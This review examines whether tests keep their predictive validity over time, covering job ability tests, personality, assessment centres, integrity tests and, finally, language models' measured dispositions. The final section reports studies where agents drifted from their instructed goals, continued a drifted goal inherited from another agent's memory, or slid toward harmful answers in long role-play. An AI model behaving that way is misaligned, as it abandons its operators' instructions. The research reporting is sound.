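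If the theory holds for jobs, general ability should lose validity with experience in consistent jobs but not in inconsistent ones, and psychomotor ability should gain validity mainly in consistent jobs. The results only partly supported these predictions.

The comparison was cross-sectional, so its veterans were only the workers who had stayed, which can make the results misleading. Suppose a test would have a validity of .30 for performance in both the first and fifth years if everyone stayed, and performance in the two years correlates .60. If the 30 per cent of workers with the lowest performance leave after the first year, the validity for fifth-year performance among those who remain is .24. A researcher who compared all the novices with the veterans would find a validity .06 lower among the veterans, even though it would not have fallen if everyone had stayed. The bias can also go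 the other way, for example if an employer used to hire from a broader range of applicants, so that its veterans differ more in ability than its recent recruits.

Schmidt, Hunter, Outerbridge and Goff (1988) made a similar comparison among nearly 1,500 soldiers in four jobs, including cook and tank crew member. They examined whether the performance gap between high-ability and low-ability workers narrows, widens or stays the same with experience. They found that the gap stayed about the same on hands-on work samples, tests of job knowledge and supervisors' ratings, and that the validity of general ability was nearly constant up to five years of experience.

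Some of this apparent conflict with Ackerman may come from using different criteria. His experiments measured how quickly people responded, whereas a job knowledge test measures how much a worker has learned and remembered. That should depend on general ability at any stage of a career. After a year, a cook may chop onions automatically but still need to reason about what to do when a delivery doesn't arrive. Supervisors who judge the cook's work as a whole will notice both the routine skill and the reasoning.

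In *On the myth and the reality of the temporal validity degradation*, their review of evidence on general mental ability tests, Reeve and Bonaccio (2011) also consider whether what the scores measure is stable over time. This matters in comparisons like these because experienced workers who took the test recently may owe part of their scores to what they learned on the job.

### Weekly output in a factory

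Deadrick and Madigan (1990) followed the same sewing-machine operators from week to week, which avoided the problem of comparing different people. Their criterion was output, so a supervisor's changing opinions could not affect it. The operators' rank order drifted, as it usually does, but cognitive ability predicted output better as time went on. Psychomotor ability predicted it about equally well throughout, and previous experience predicted it less and less well.

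This is direct evidence that workers can change rank while a test gains validity, a point Ackerman had argued against Henry and Hulin. But it also fits poorly with Ackerman's own theory. Operating a sewing machine looks like a fairly consistent manual task, so on that theory general ability should have lost validity and psychomotor ability should have gained it.

The work may have been less consistent than it looks if operators had to switch between garments or fabrics. This explanation is convincing only if someone measures the consistency of the work independently. Otherwise, researchers could call any job inconsistent whenever cognitive ability keeps its validity. Abler operators may also have learned faster, and their lead may still have been growing when the study ended.

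Ability tests may also gain validity because the advantage of previous experience fades. Employers often accept a lower test score from an applicant who has done the work before. Ability and experience may then be negatively correlated among the people they hire, so the advantage of experience can initially hide the advantage of ability.

Suppose ability and experience correlate −.30 among new operators. Early output depends on ability with a weight of .30 and on experience with a weight of .40, when all three are in standard units. Later, the weight of experience falls to .10 as the newcomers catch up, while the weight of ability stays at .30. If the overall spread of output is unchanged, the validities are:

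| | Early output | Later output |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | .30 − (.30 × .40) = .18 | .30 − (.30 × .10) = .27 |
| Experience | .40 − (.30 × .30) = .31 | .10 − (.30 × .30) = .01 |

The validity of cognitive ability rises by half, although ability matters no more to the work than before. The numbers are invented, but researchers can check for this effect by studying only operators who had the same experience when they were hired. If validity still rises among them, hidden differences in experience are not the cause.

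### Keil and Cortina's challenge

Keil and Cortina (2001) tested the theory against many earlier studies. They found that validity tended to fall over time for cognitive, perceptual and psychomotor abilities, in consistent and inconsistent tasks. The fall often followed a curve, with periods of faster and slower change.

This contradicts both of the theory's distinctive claims, that psychomotor ability gains validity with practice on consistent tasks and that general ability keeps its validity on inconsistent ones. It agrees better with Hulin and colleagues' finding that validity declined for most tests. An average across studies can hide exceptions, though, and researchers who classify old experiments by consistency have to rely on published descriptions of the tasks. Tasks with both fixed and changing parts are hard to classify. Misclassification would make consistent and inconsistent tasks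 look more alike than they are, but it would not easily explain why psychomotor validity fell when the theory predicted a rise.

The results from Schmidt and his co-authors conflict less with studies of practice than they seem to. Many of those studies follow people from their first attempt, when they are changing fastest, while the soldiers were already doing their jobs. Validity could fall during the first hours or weeks and then remain steady for years. But that wouldn't explain why cognitive test scores gained validity for sewing-machine operators during ordinary work. That finding contradicts both a general rule that ability tests lose validity and a simple reading of Ackerman's theory.

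### When the duties change

Murphy (1989) proposed that workers alternate between two stages. In a *transition stage*, they are new to the job or their duties have changed, and cognitive ability matters most because they have to learn unfamiliar tasks and make decisions without relevant experience. In a *maintenance stage*, they know the work well, so ability matters less, and motivation and personality matter more.

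Ackerman's phases describe how a person learns one task, whereas Murphy's stages can repeat throughout a career and have no fixed length. Tenure is therefore only a rough guide to a worker's stage. An agent with ten years' experience goes back into transition when the airline replaces its booking system, while another with six months' experience may already be in maintenance.

Suppose a cognitive test has a validity of .40 for workers in transition and .20 for those in maintenance, and that the two groups have the same average and spread on both test and performance. New recruits are all in transition, so the validity among them is .40. If a quarter of the veterans are in transition at any given time, the validity among veterans is .25 (.25 × .40 + .75 × .20). An employer would see validity fall by over a third and then level off, and might mistake this for a permanent loss. If a new booking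 system put all the veterans into transition, the validity among them would return to .40.

Murphy's idea may explain why studies of different jobs disagree, but to test it, researchers need to know when duties changed. If they treat high validity as evidence that workers were in transition, the explanation is circular. The college studies have a similar limitation. Dahlke and colleagues traced most of the loss of validity to changes in what determined grades, but researchers can't tell which students faced unfamiliar work just from knowing that a year of college has passed.

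Steele-Johnson, Osburn and Pieper (2000), in *A Review and Extension of Current Models of Dynamic Criteria*, reviewed research from workplaces, laboratories and classrooms and tried to combine the competing accounts. In their model, features of the task, the job and the organisation can all affect how stable performance is and how closely it is related to ability. For an airline agent, these features might be how predictable the calls are, whether the agent rotates between sales and complaints, and whether management introduces a bonus for speed. A bonus could change which agents perform best even if the calls stayed the same, and neither Ackerman's phases nor Murphy's stages would lead a researcher to look for that effect.

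A model this broad is useful mainly for deciding what to record. It could fit almost any pattern of validities after the fact, so researchers would have to predict beforehand which features will raise validity and which will lower it.

### Jobs whose tasks keep changing

Ackerman's theory predicts that in a job that never becomes routine, general ability will keep its validity, while perceptual speed and psychomotor ability will gain little. An agent who handles a different problem on every call stays in the first phase regardless of experience.

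Most jobs mix routine with novelty. When the two are separate parts of the work, people can make the routine parts automatic, but the unpredictable parts still limit how well they perform. Suppose that, across call-center agents, keyboard time per call has a standard deviation of 10 seconds, problem-solving time has a standard deviation of 30 seconds, and the two are uncorrelated. If psychomotor ability correlates .40 with keyboard speed only, and general ability correlates .40 with problem-solving speed only, their validities for total call length are .13 and .38. Psychomotor ability has the lower validity because keyboard work accounts for only a tenth of the variance in call length.

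If a job is routine between occasional large changes, the theory predicts that the validity of general ability will fall as people learn each new system and rise again when the next one arrives. The rise may be smaller after the first change, because a new booking system usually keeps some of the old rules and agents can reuse routines they already know. An employer that validates its test shortly after a change will therefore get a higher figure than one that waits until everyone has settled in. The employer could test this prediction by keeping agents' original scores and comparing how strongly they correlate with the same agents' performance just before and just after the change.

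## Do personality and integrity measures lose validity over the years?

Personality measures don't show the general decline in validity found for ability tests. In a study of Belgian medical students, the validity of one trait more than doubled over seven years, and some qualities that assessors look for in future managers also predict careers better as time passes. These increases occur even though people's rankings change faster on personality than on ability. There is little good evidence on whether integrity tests, which aim to predict theft and other misconduct, lose validity over time.

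### How stable are the scores?

Most researchers describe personality using the *Big Five* traits: neuroticism, extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness. In 1996, Peterson and colleagues suspected that scores on such traits would be less stable than ability scores among people aged about 18 to 25. They had little good data, but later studies support their suspicion.

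The broadest recent meta-analysis, *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), pooled longitudinal studies of 178,503 people. Rank-order stability increased through childhood and adolescence and reached a plateau in young adulthood, with little sign of a further increase after age 25. A trait score from an applicant of 25 should therefore be about as stable as one from an applicant of 45. Scores on narrow or maladaptive traits were less stable than scores on broad traits. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, note that several studies found a decline in stability in old age and others did not.

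*Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports on young adults in Geneva who filled in the same personality questionnaire at the start of medical school, after three years and after six. Averaged over the five traits, scores correlated .68 between the first and third years, .69 between the third and sixth, and .56 between the first and sixth. For comparison, Breit et al. (2024), in *Stability of Cognitive Abilities*, estimated that cognitive ability scores at age 20 correlate .76 over five years.

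Part of this gap is measurement error. If the Geneva scores follow a quasi-simplex, their reliability is about .83 (.675 × .692 ÷ .564), so the students' true standing correlated about .68 over six years. Correcting the ability figure for a reliability of .90 raises it to .84, so personality still looks clearly less stable.

The correlation may not fall much further. According to Replication Index's *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019), a blog post on German panel data, Anusic and Schimmack estimated in 2016 that about 70 per cent of the reliable variance in personality is lasting. If so, true scores would still correlate about .70 after decades. An older approach predicts a larger decline. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) reanalyses early studies by Crook and gets a stability of .96 per year. Assuming a constant rate of change, which the post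 describes as doubtful, stability would be .65 over ten years and would keep falling.

Personality also seems to be less stable when people's lives are changing. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* followed college students through four waves of testing. For most traits, though not neuroticism or openness, scores from the first two waves correlated less strongly with each other than scores from the last two. Employers often test people who are about to start a first job or move to a new city, and those scores may go out of date faster than the long-run figures suggest.

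A change in a trait's average level is a separate matter and doesn't by itself lower validity. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, combined eight large panels from four countries and found that average trait levels change over life about as much as life satisfaction or income, and often more. In Geneva, average agreeableness rose by .72 standard deviations in six years, while the first and last agreeableness scores correlated .50.

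If changes in people were the only influence, a trait score would lose about a third of its validity in six years at the Geneva rate. A validity of .18, for example, would fall to .12.

### Rising validity in medical school

The main evidence suggests that personality measures gain validity over the years. In *Personality scale validities increase throughout medical school*, Lievens, Ones and Dilchert (2009) studied a whole country's 1997 intake of medical students, 627 in the first year and 306 in the seventh. They correlated Big Five scores with grade averages as the students advanced. The operational validity of conscientiousness rose from .18 to .45. Operational validity normally corrects for range restriction and for error in the criterion, but not for error in the test. Openness and extraversion also gained validity.

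The increase in the validity of conscientiousness from .18 to .45 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two values are treated as ordinary correlations from separate samples, they differ by more than four standard errors. The corrections widen the true margin of error, but probably not enough to account for a difference of .27.

The rise is also hard to reconcile with how much people change. If the Belgian students' true standing on conscientiousness shifted as much as people's did in Geneva, and final-year grades depended on conscientiousness in that year, then a test given that year would have correlated with grades at about .66 (.45 ÷ .68). That is implausibly high for a personality questionnaire. Either these students changed less, or grades depended mainly on the lasting part of conscientiousness, or .45 is an overestimate.

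### Did dropout cause the increase?

Half the students had left by the seventh year. MinnPost (2009) reports that most left because of poor grades, and HealthDay adds that early leavers tended to be low in conscientiousness and high in openness. The students who remained may simply have been a different group from those who started.

But, as in the comparison of novices with veterans, losing the weakest performers should lower validity. For example, conscientiousness might have a validity of .18 in both years if everyone stayed, and grades in the two years might correlate .60. If the half with the lower first-year grades left, the validity for seventh-year grades would be .13. The unconscientious students who remained would mostly have other strengths, such as ability, which would hide part of the advantage of being conscientious.

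To avoid the problem, an analyst might look only at students who finished. In this example, that creates the opposite bias, because their first-year grades are bunched together. Validity among these students is .11 in the first year and .13 in the seventh, so it appears to rise slightly even though nothing has changed. This artifact is far too small to explain an increase of .27.

A correction for range restriction could not have created most of the increase either. Even if the survivors' conscientiousness scores had varied 15 per cent less than those of the original group, the standard correction would have raised a validity of .39 to only .45.

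### Looser supervision or different work?

One reason to expect validity to rise over time is that beginners have little freedom. A new airline agent follows a script, a trainer listens to the calls, and a supervisor checks the bookings, so careless and careful agents produce much the same work. A year later nobody is checking, and the careful agent's habits start to show in the results. On this account, training and supervision initially suppress the trait's effects.

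The changing-task explanation also applies to personality. Medical students mostly learn basic sciences such as biochemistry and anatomy in their early years, and later they work with patients. Medical Xpress (2009) reports that extraversion hurt performance in the preclinical years, probably because it drew students away from studying. Lievens and his co-authors linked the later gains in the validity of extraversion and openness to the growing share of applied practice in the curriculum.

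The change in extraversion's effect helps distinguish these accounts. Close supervision can shrink a trait's effect towards zero, but it can't easily turn an advantage into a disadvantage. If extraversion hurt early grades and helped later ones, the work, or at least what teachers gave marks for, must have changed.

Conscientiousness is harder to explain, because it helped from the start. The Geneva students' final examination provides a partial test. It had a multiple-choice part and a practical part in which examiners watched students perform clinical tasks. Both took place at about the same time, so a difference in prediction between them reflects what each part measured, not how old the personality scores were. Other things being equal, a student one standard deviation higher in extraversion on entry scored about .05 standard deviations higher on the multiple-choice part and .14 higher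 on the practical part. For conscientiousness, the figures were .14 and .09.

The practical format therefore favoured extraverts, as the changing-task explanation predicts, but it gave conscientious students no extra advantage. The differences are small, and with 272 students they could be due to chance.

Looser supervision may explain part of the rise in conscientiousness's predictive validity. The Geneva researchers thought the competitive examination at the end of the first year forces nearly everyone to be diligent, after which students can relax. Average conscientiousness fell by about a third of a standard deviation in the first three years. But they also cite a study in which conscientious medical students learned more than others in the preclinical years and then acquired less clinical knowledge. If that result holds up, the Belgian increase doesn't apply to every medical school or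 every kind of grade.

### Sales staff in stable and changing jobs

Conscientious people may also gradually come to outperform others, because each year's learning builds on the last. Thoresen, Bradley and colleagues (2004), in *The big five personality traits and individual job performance growth trajectories*, looked for such growth in two samples of pharmaceutical sales representatives, one in Murphy's maintenance stage and the other in the transition stage. They modelled each person's sales over time and tested which traits predicted the overall level of sales and which predicted growth.

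In the maintenance sample, conscientiousness and extraversion both predicted total sales, but only conscientiousness predicted growth. This difference can send two validities in opposite directions. Suppose both traits correlate .15 with sales in the first year, and conscientiousness also correlates .20 with yearly growth, which has a standard deviation of .30 and is unrelated to first-year sales. The validities would then be:

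| | First year | One year later | Two years later | Four years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .15 | .20 | .23 | .25 |
| Extraversion | .15 | .14 | .13 | .10 |

Extraversion predicts the same difference in sales in the last column as in the first. Its validity falls because the representatives' sales have grown at different rates and so are more spread out.

In the transitional sample, agreeableness and openness predicted both overall sales and how sales changed over time. Murphy had expected personality to matter mainly in the maintenance stage, so this result only partly supports him. The samples also contained different people, who may have differed in more than job stage. A stronger study would follow the same representatives as they moved from one stage to the other.

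A trait can predict later performance even if it is unrelated to performance at first. In *Openness to experience as a predictor of job performance trajectories*, Minbashian, Earl and Bright tracked 129 newly employed professionals for four years. Typical performance improved at a slowing rate, peaked just before the end of the third year and then declined. Openness was unrelated to initial performance and to the initial rate of improvement, so an employer that checked its openness scale after one year would probably have dropped it. But improvement slowed less among people high in openness.

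The longest records come from three studies that followed people from early childhood to retirement. Judge, Higgins and colleagues (1999) used them in *The Big Five Personality Traits, General Mental Ability, and Career Success* and found that conscientiousness positively predicted career success. This makes a complete loss of validity unlikely, but income and occupational status build up over decades, so late-career success partly reflects early advantages.

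### Assessment centres

In an *assessment centre*, trained assessors watch candidates take part in exercises such as a group discussion, rate them on several qualities and combine the ratings into an overall score. The ratings are based on observed behavior rather than candidates' descriptions of themselves, but they reflect ability as well as disposition.

Jansen and Stoop (2001), in *The dynamics of assessment center validity*, followed 679 university graduates for seven years after an assessment center that included a group discussion and an exercise in analysis and presentation. Among graduates with seven years' tenure, the overall score predicted average salary growth with a validity of .39, corrected for range restriction and differences in starting salary. Ratings of firmness predicted salary growth throughout, and more strongly over time. Ratings of interpersonal effectiveness predicted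 it only after some years.

Averaging salary growth over more years can by itself raise validity. Suppose an assessment score correlates .45 with a graduate's lasting rate of salary growth, and lasting differences account for 30 per cent of the variance in any single year. The score's validity is then .25 for one year's growth and .39 for the seven-year average, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. This may have contributed to the increase for firmness. But averaging would multiply every validity by the same factor, so it can't explain why interpersonal effectiveness had no validity at first and gained some later. A more likely reason is that graduates gradually take on managerial work, where dealing with people matters more.

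Salary has another weakness as a criterion. If managers see the assessment results, they may give the best-rated graduates better projects and faster promotion, and the scores would help cause the success they predict.

Hermelin, Lievens and Robertson (2007), in *The Validity of Assessment Centres for the Prediction of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, combined 27 validity coefficients from 5,850 people and found a corrected average of .28. The coefficients correlated only .10 with the time between the assessment and the supervisor's rating, so validity was not lower in studies with longer intervals.

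With 27 coefficients, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.29 to .46. A better reason to doubt a large effect is that sampling error accounted for 84 per cent of the variation between studies. The remaining variation has a standard deviation of about .04, so the time interval can explain little. Hermelin and his co-authors were more cautious because they thought chance had probably made the studies look unusually alike, and real differences might still exist.

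### Integrity tests

An *integrity test* asks applicants about their attitudes to theft and their past misconduct, or measures related traits such as dependability. In *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (2012), Van Iddekinge and colleagues pooled 104 studies. The average corrected validity was .32 for counterproductive work behavior, such as theft and unexcused absence, and .15 for job performance. For counterproductive behavior, validity was .42 when employees reported their own misconduct and .15 when the data came from employers' records.

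These averages don't show whether validity falls with time, and sorting the studies by length of follow-up could easily mislead. Researchers can collect self-reports on the day of the test, whereas records of misconduct take months or years to accumulate. Short studies may therefore show higher validity because they use self-reports, and a reader could mistake this difference in criteria for decay.

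Rare events also make it hard to compare validity over time. Suppose a test correlates .30 with an underlying tendency to steal, and the employer catches the people with the strongest tendency first. If it has caught 2 per cent of its staff after one year, the correlation between test scores and being caught is only .10. If it has caught 10 per cent after five years, the correlation is .18. The correlation rises because more people have been caught, while the test's correlation with the underlying tendency is still .30.

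An employer that counted each year separately might instead see validity fall, because it catches fewer people in later years after dismissing the worst offenders. If it catches 1 per cent in the fifth year, and the test is still as strongly related to the tendency to steal among the remaining staff, the correlation for that year is .08. The same test can appear to gain or lose validity depending on whether the employer counts all thefts to date or only recent ones. A fair comparison needs periods of equal length, similar rates of detection and the same kind of record.

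### Measuring disposition and behavior repeatedly

Very few studies have measured both personality and performance more than once. Lievens and colleagues had grades from several years but personality scores only from admission. The Geneva researchers had three sets of personality scores but took their main measure of performance from the final examination. Dahlke and colleagues were able to separate the effect of a score's age from that of the stage of training for ability, but neither of these designs can do so for personality.

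Measuring conscientiousness and performance repeatedly would show whether recent conscientiousness scores predict late performance better than old ones. If old and recent scores predict late performance equally well, and both predict it better than they predict early performance, the stable part of the trait has come to matter more.

The results may also differ for job applicants. The Geneva students volunteered for a research project and had little to gain from flattering answers, whereas applicants have a job to gain. If an employer later retested the people it hired, their scores might change only because they no longer needed to make a good impression.

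## How stable are the measured dispositions of AI models?

Language models score about the same on tests of how they tend to behave (disposition measures) when researchers repeat the same questions in the same format. Their scores are less stable when the format changes, a conversation runs long, or a developer releases a new version. Most researchers have recorded how much each model's behavior changes, but few have reported whether models keep their rank order, even though a correlation across models falls substantially only if that order changes.

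### What takes the place of the person?

In hiring, each case in a validity coefficient is a person. For AI, researchers first have to decide what counts as a case. It could be a model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, which stay fixed while people use the model. It could also be a configured agent, meaning the weights plus a system prompt (a company's standing instructions to the model), tools such as a booking database, and any memory of earlier sessions.

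Suppose the airline wants software agents to handle its bookings. To help choose a model, it could score ten models on a cooperation game and correlate the scores with how each model later deals with other companies' agents. To help choose a prompt, it could write ten system prompts for a single model and compute the same correlation across the ten resulting agents. Neither correlation can replace the other, because only the ten models differ in their weights.

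A bare model's scores can be a poor guide to the agents that companies build from it. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of personality scores in different situations, language models gave nearly the same scores in five repeated trials under neutral conditions. The bare models' scores shifted only moderately when the researchers placed them in various locations and life events. Agents built with AutoGen, a software framework for combining models, lost nearly 20 points of conscientiousness in several locations, and agents built with CAMEL, a similar framework, lost about 4 to 6. An airline should therefore test the whole agent it plans to use, and test it again when it changes the prompt, the tools or the memory.

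Much of the human debate carries over to models once the unit of analysis is chosen. Measurement error and range restriction lower correlations among models just as they do among workers, and the changing-task explanation applies whenever users bring new kinds of work or other agents behave differently. The changing-person explanation needs more care because a model with frozen weights does not learn from the calls it answers. Its behavior can change only if the developer updates it, the company using it gives it a new prompt, its memory fills up, or a single conversation grows long.

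Samples are also much smaller. A study of 25 models is large for this research, but at that size an observed correlation of .42 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from .03 to .70. Models from the same developer tend to resemble one another, so the 25 are not independent cases.

### Updates

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. This was a change in performance rather than disposition, but it showed that updates can make one model better and another worse at the same task within three months.

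The largest body of evidence on cooperation comes from Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). He had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, ten of which measured cooperation. These ten included the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The table shows how often successive small models from two companies cooperated. The averages are calculated from his figures.

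| Generation | OpenAI | Google | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3% | 29.3% |
| Middle | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5% | 33.5% |
| Latest | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% | 31.6% |

The average cooperation score barely changed, but the order of the models reversed. A company that chose OpenAI's small model for its cooperation score and then upgraded twice would have ended up with the much less cooperative of the two. Affonso ran at least 56 trials for each model, which keeps the standard error below 7 percentage points, so chance can't explain the reversal.

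He describes OpenAI's decline as a fall in cooperation from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, but the lower figure belongs to GPT-5 Nano, a smaller class of model than GPT-4o Mini. He also writes that GPT-5 Mini defects 33 times as often as GPT-4o Mini. By his own figures, it cooperated about an eighth as often and defected less than twice as often (94 per cent of the time, compared with 50). The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, so the decline may be confined to small models. That comparison is uncertain too, because the larger models played only against fixed strategies, playing each game once against each opponent, while the small ones also played one another.

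Anthropic's four larger models, from versions 4.5 and 4.6, varied less, all cooperating between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent of the time. But these are closely spaced versions, and measurements of human performance also correlate most when they are taken close together in time.

Comparing versions across studies is riskier. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models wrote strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the strategies then competed in simulated populations. GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies produced cooperative outcomes up to 70 per cent of the time, whereas GPT-5 Mini hardly ever cooperated in Affonso's games. The newer version may be more cooperative, or writing a strategy in advance may bring out different behavior from choosing round by round. According to the study, researchers can tell whether the change of version or a difference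 between the studies is responsible only by rerunning the older model under identical conditions.

Moral judgments also shift between versions. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The distance between human judgments and those of Google's smallest Gemma model grew from 1.1 to 1.2 to 2.0 over three versions. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that more capable models differed more from a human baseline at every major developer, though it used a small sample of questions. Neither result shows whether the models changed rank. Distance from human opinion is also a poor basis for ranking, since two models can be equally far from it in opposite directions.

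A model's behavior can change even when its name does not. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that OpenAI can redirect to updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed between the tests. To judge such changes, researchers need to know how often a single version gives different answers when a test is repeated. Chen and colleagues had reported rates of 2.8 and 7.0 per cent, but few others have measured this.

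A model's behavior can change even when users request a fixed version. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared answers from the same version of a model in June and August. One component of its bias had halved, another was exactly the same, and the model had begun to refuse two questions about veterinary matters. The likely cause was the provider's own software, including its rules for when the model reasons before it answers. Users cannot hold those rules constant, even if the model's weights stay the same. A total score could also have hidden the change.

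Models may still be recognisably different from one another after a few weeks. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), chatbots rated the same items repeatedly. After 25 days, the ratings of four chatbots had moved by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points per item on presidential actions, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points that separated them from other models on the same day. Part of the movement probably came from changing the order of the items. The comparison measured how close the models stayed to their earlier answers, but it did not measure whether they kept the same rank order.

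None of these studies reports a stability coefficient for models' scores before and after an update. Affonso's figures show that the order of two product lines can reverse, but two lines are far too few to estimate how stable rank order is in general.

### New prompts

A system prompt can change a model's scores without changing its weights. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave models questionnaires on the Big Five and on three undesirable traits, including narcissism. Instructions to act as a teacher or a Buddhist monk lowered scores on the undesirable traits, and instructions based on a clinical description of antisocial personality raised them.

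The same change of prompt also affects some models more than others, which can alter their rank order. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) rewrote an ambiguous system prompt to state that an investment agent had to use its whole budget, including money already invested. GPT-5-mini had struggled with its goal but now followed it consistently, while most other models improved slightly or not at all. A test that used only the ambiguous prompt would have ranked GPT-5-mini too low for a company that gives its agent clearer instructions.

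A new prompt also may not override the influence of the earlier conversation. In another of their experiments, models spent 15 steps maximising profit before the researchers changed the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Models from the GPT and Gemini families switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although Claude usually succeeded when it reasoned before answering.

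### Long conversations and accumulated memory

A model rereads the conversation so far before each reply, so earlier messages can alter its behavior even though its weights are fixed. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this in three openly available models in *The Assistant Axis*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They recorded each model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes while producing text, both in its normal role as an assistant and while it played characters such as a ghost or a bard. The difference between the average activations in the two conditions gave them a scale for how assistant-like a model's activations are. They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with other models acting as the users.

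The models stayed close to their normal role in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. When the researchers put a model into various roles and then asked a harmful question, its position on the scale correlated .39 to .52 with the rate of harmful answers. This correlation is across role-play set-ups within one model, so it doesn't show that the scale can predict which of several models will cause more harm.

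The latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far that position moved from the previous reply. The model was therefore mostly reacting to the current message rather than changing gradually over the conversation. This looks more like a changing task than a changing person, although users' messages also depend on the earlier conversation.

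Longer sessions may have more lasting effects. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that models from ten organisations drifted away from the usual assistant style in long coding sessions. Compaction, in which software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, did not reliably reverse the drift, but a single exchange designed to restore the normal style did. The contrast with Lu and colleagues' coding conversations may come from the length of the sessions or from the measure, since *ContextEcho* used models to judge style rather than measuring activations. The size of the drift also depended on which model did the judging, and the comparison between models used one representative session.

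Some drift makes agents more alike. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), researchers told three models to be sarcastic or cold and followed them for 100 turns. Sarcastic versions of DeepSeek and GPT became much less hostile, and cold versions of all three models became warmer. Such convergence can lower validity even if the agents' true ranking stays the same. Suppose real differences between prompted agents account for 80 per cent of the variance in their measured behavior, and a test predicts that behavior with a validity of .50. If the real differences shrink by half while measurement error stays the same, reliability falls from .80 to .50 and validity from .50 to .40.

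Asking the agent about itself may not reveal the change. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models assigned a strongly marked persona described themselves almost identically at turns 6 and 18 of a conversation (a change of +0.20). But observers' ratings of how strongly the persona came through fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the persona's wording.

Agents that carry out tasks can also pick up behavior from their records. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues used a simulated stock market to measure *goal drift*, an agent's departure from the goal in its instructions. Every agent they tested drifted more when it had to adapt over a long run and messages pushed it towards a competing goal. Menon and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps, while the older GPT-4o-mini was the only model that strayed from its instructions.

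In a second test, the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, with its record still in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the original goal. A model that inherits another agent's memory therefore counts as a different test subject from the same model with a clean start. The newer models had all scored about zero on the first test, an extreme case of range restriction, so those scores could not predict which models would fail the second.

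*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports more stability. Models played personas with assigned values in simulated societies, and even for the least stable model, only 6.4 per cent of personas shifted in their values by the strict criterion. But the researchers compared each persona's first two conversations with its complete history, which includes those two. As with cumulative college grades, this overlap makes behavior look steadier than it is. If a persona had ten conversations, a true shift of 1 point between the first two and the other eight would appear as 0.8.

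*Stick to your Role!* (2024) reports rank-order stability, but among characters played by a single model. It correlated the characters' value scores after conversations on different topics and found that, for every model tested, the scores were less stable than people's values. These correlations show how well a model keeps its characters distinct, so a company can't use them to predict whether the more cooperative of two models will remain so.

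### Retests with different wording or order

Researchers usually assess the reliability of a human test across a population. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, "reliability" in AI research often refers to the consistency of one model's answers. The two can differ widely, since a model may give slightly different answers each time and still always rank above another.

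Tosato and colleagues measured consistency of the second kind in models with between 1 billion and 671 billion *parameters* (individual weights). They asked the questions in 250 random orders and prepared 100 paraphrases of each. Larger models answered more consistently, but even in those with over 400 billion parameters, answers to individual questions had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Reasoning before answering generally increased the variation. Keeping earlier answers in the conversation increased it in small models and reduced it in large ones. Questionnaires adapted for AI produced no more stable answers than the originals written for humans.

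How much this would reduce the reliability of a ranking depends on whether the errors cancel out. For example, a trait score might average nine questions, each with an error whose standard deviation is 0.3, while true trait scores also have a standard deviation of 0.3 across models. If the errors on the nine questions are unrelated, the trait score has an error of 0.1 and a reliability of .90. If a given order shifts all nine answers equally, the error stays at 0.3 and reliability is .50. Either way, researchers can remove most of this noise by averaging over many orders.

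*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on rank order. Contreras wrote questions about behavior typical of AI, such as refusing harmless requests, and put each one to 25 models 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Across models, scores from different runs correlated at .965 or higher. But the models' rankings on direct statements ("I tend to...") were unrelated to their rankings on scenarios in which they chose among four responses, with an average correlation of −.07. The scenarios were probably less reliable because there were fewer of them, but that alone is unlikely to reduce a strong correlation to near zero.

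High consistency therefore shows only that a model answers a particular form of question in a particular way. Contreras also had 151 people rate samples of the models' actual writing. On average, the models' self-descriptions correlated only .09 with these ratings. The correlation was −.14 for caution, which the raters judged most reliably, and .40 for wordiness, though with 25 models even .40 could be due to chance. A questionnaire like this hardly predicts behavior even at the time it is given, so it has little predictive validity to lose over time.

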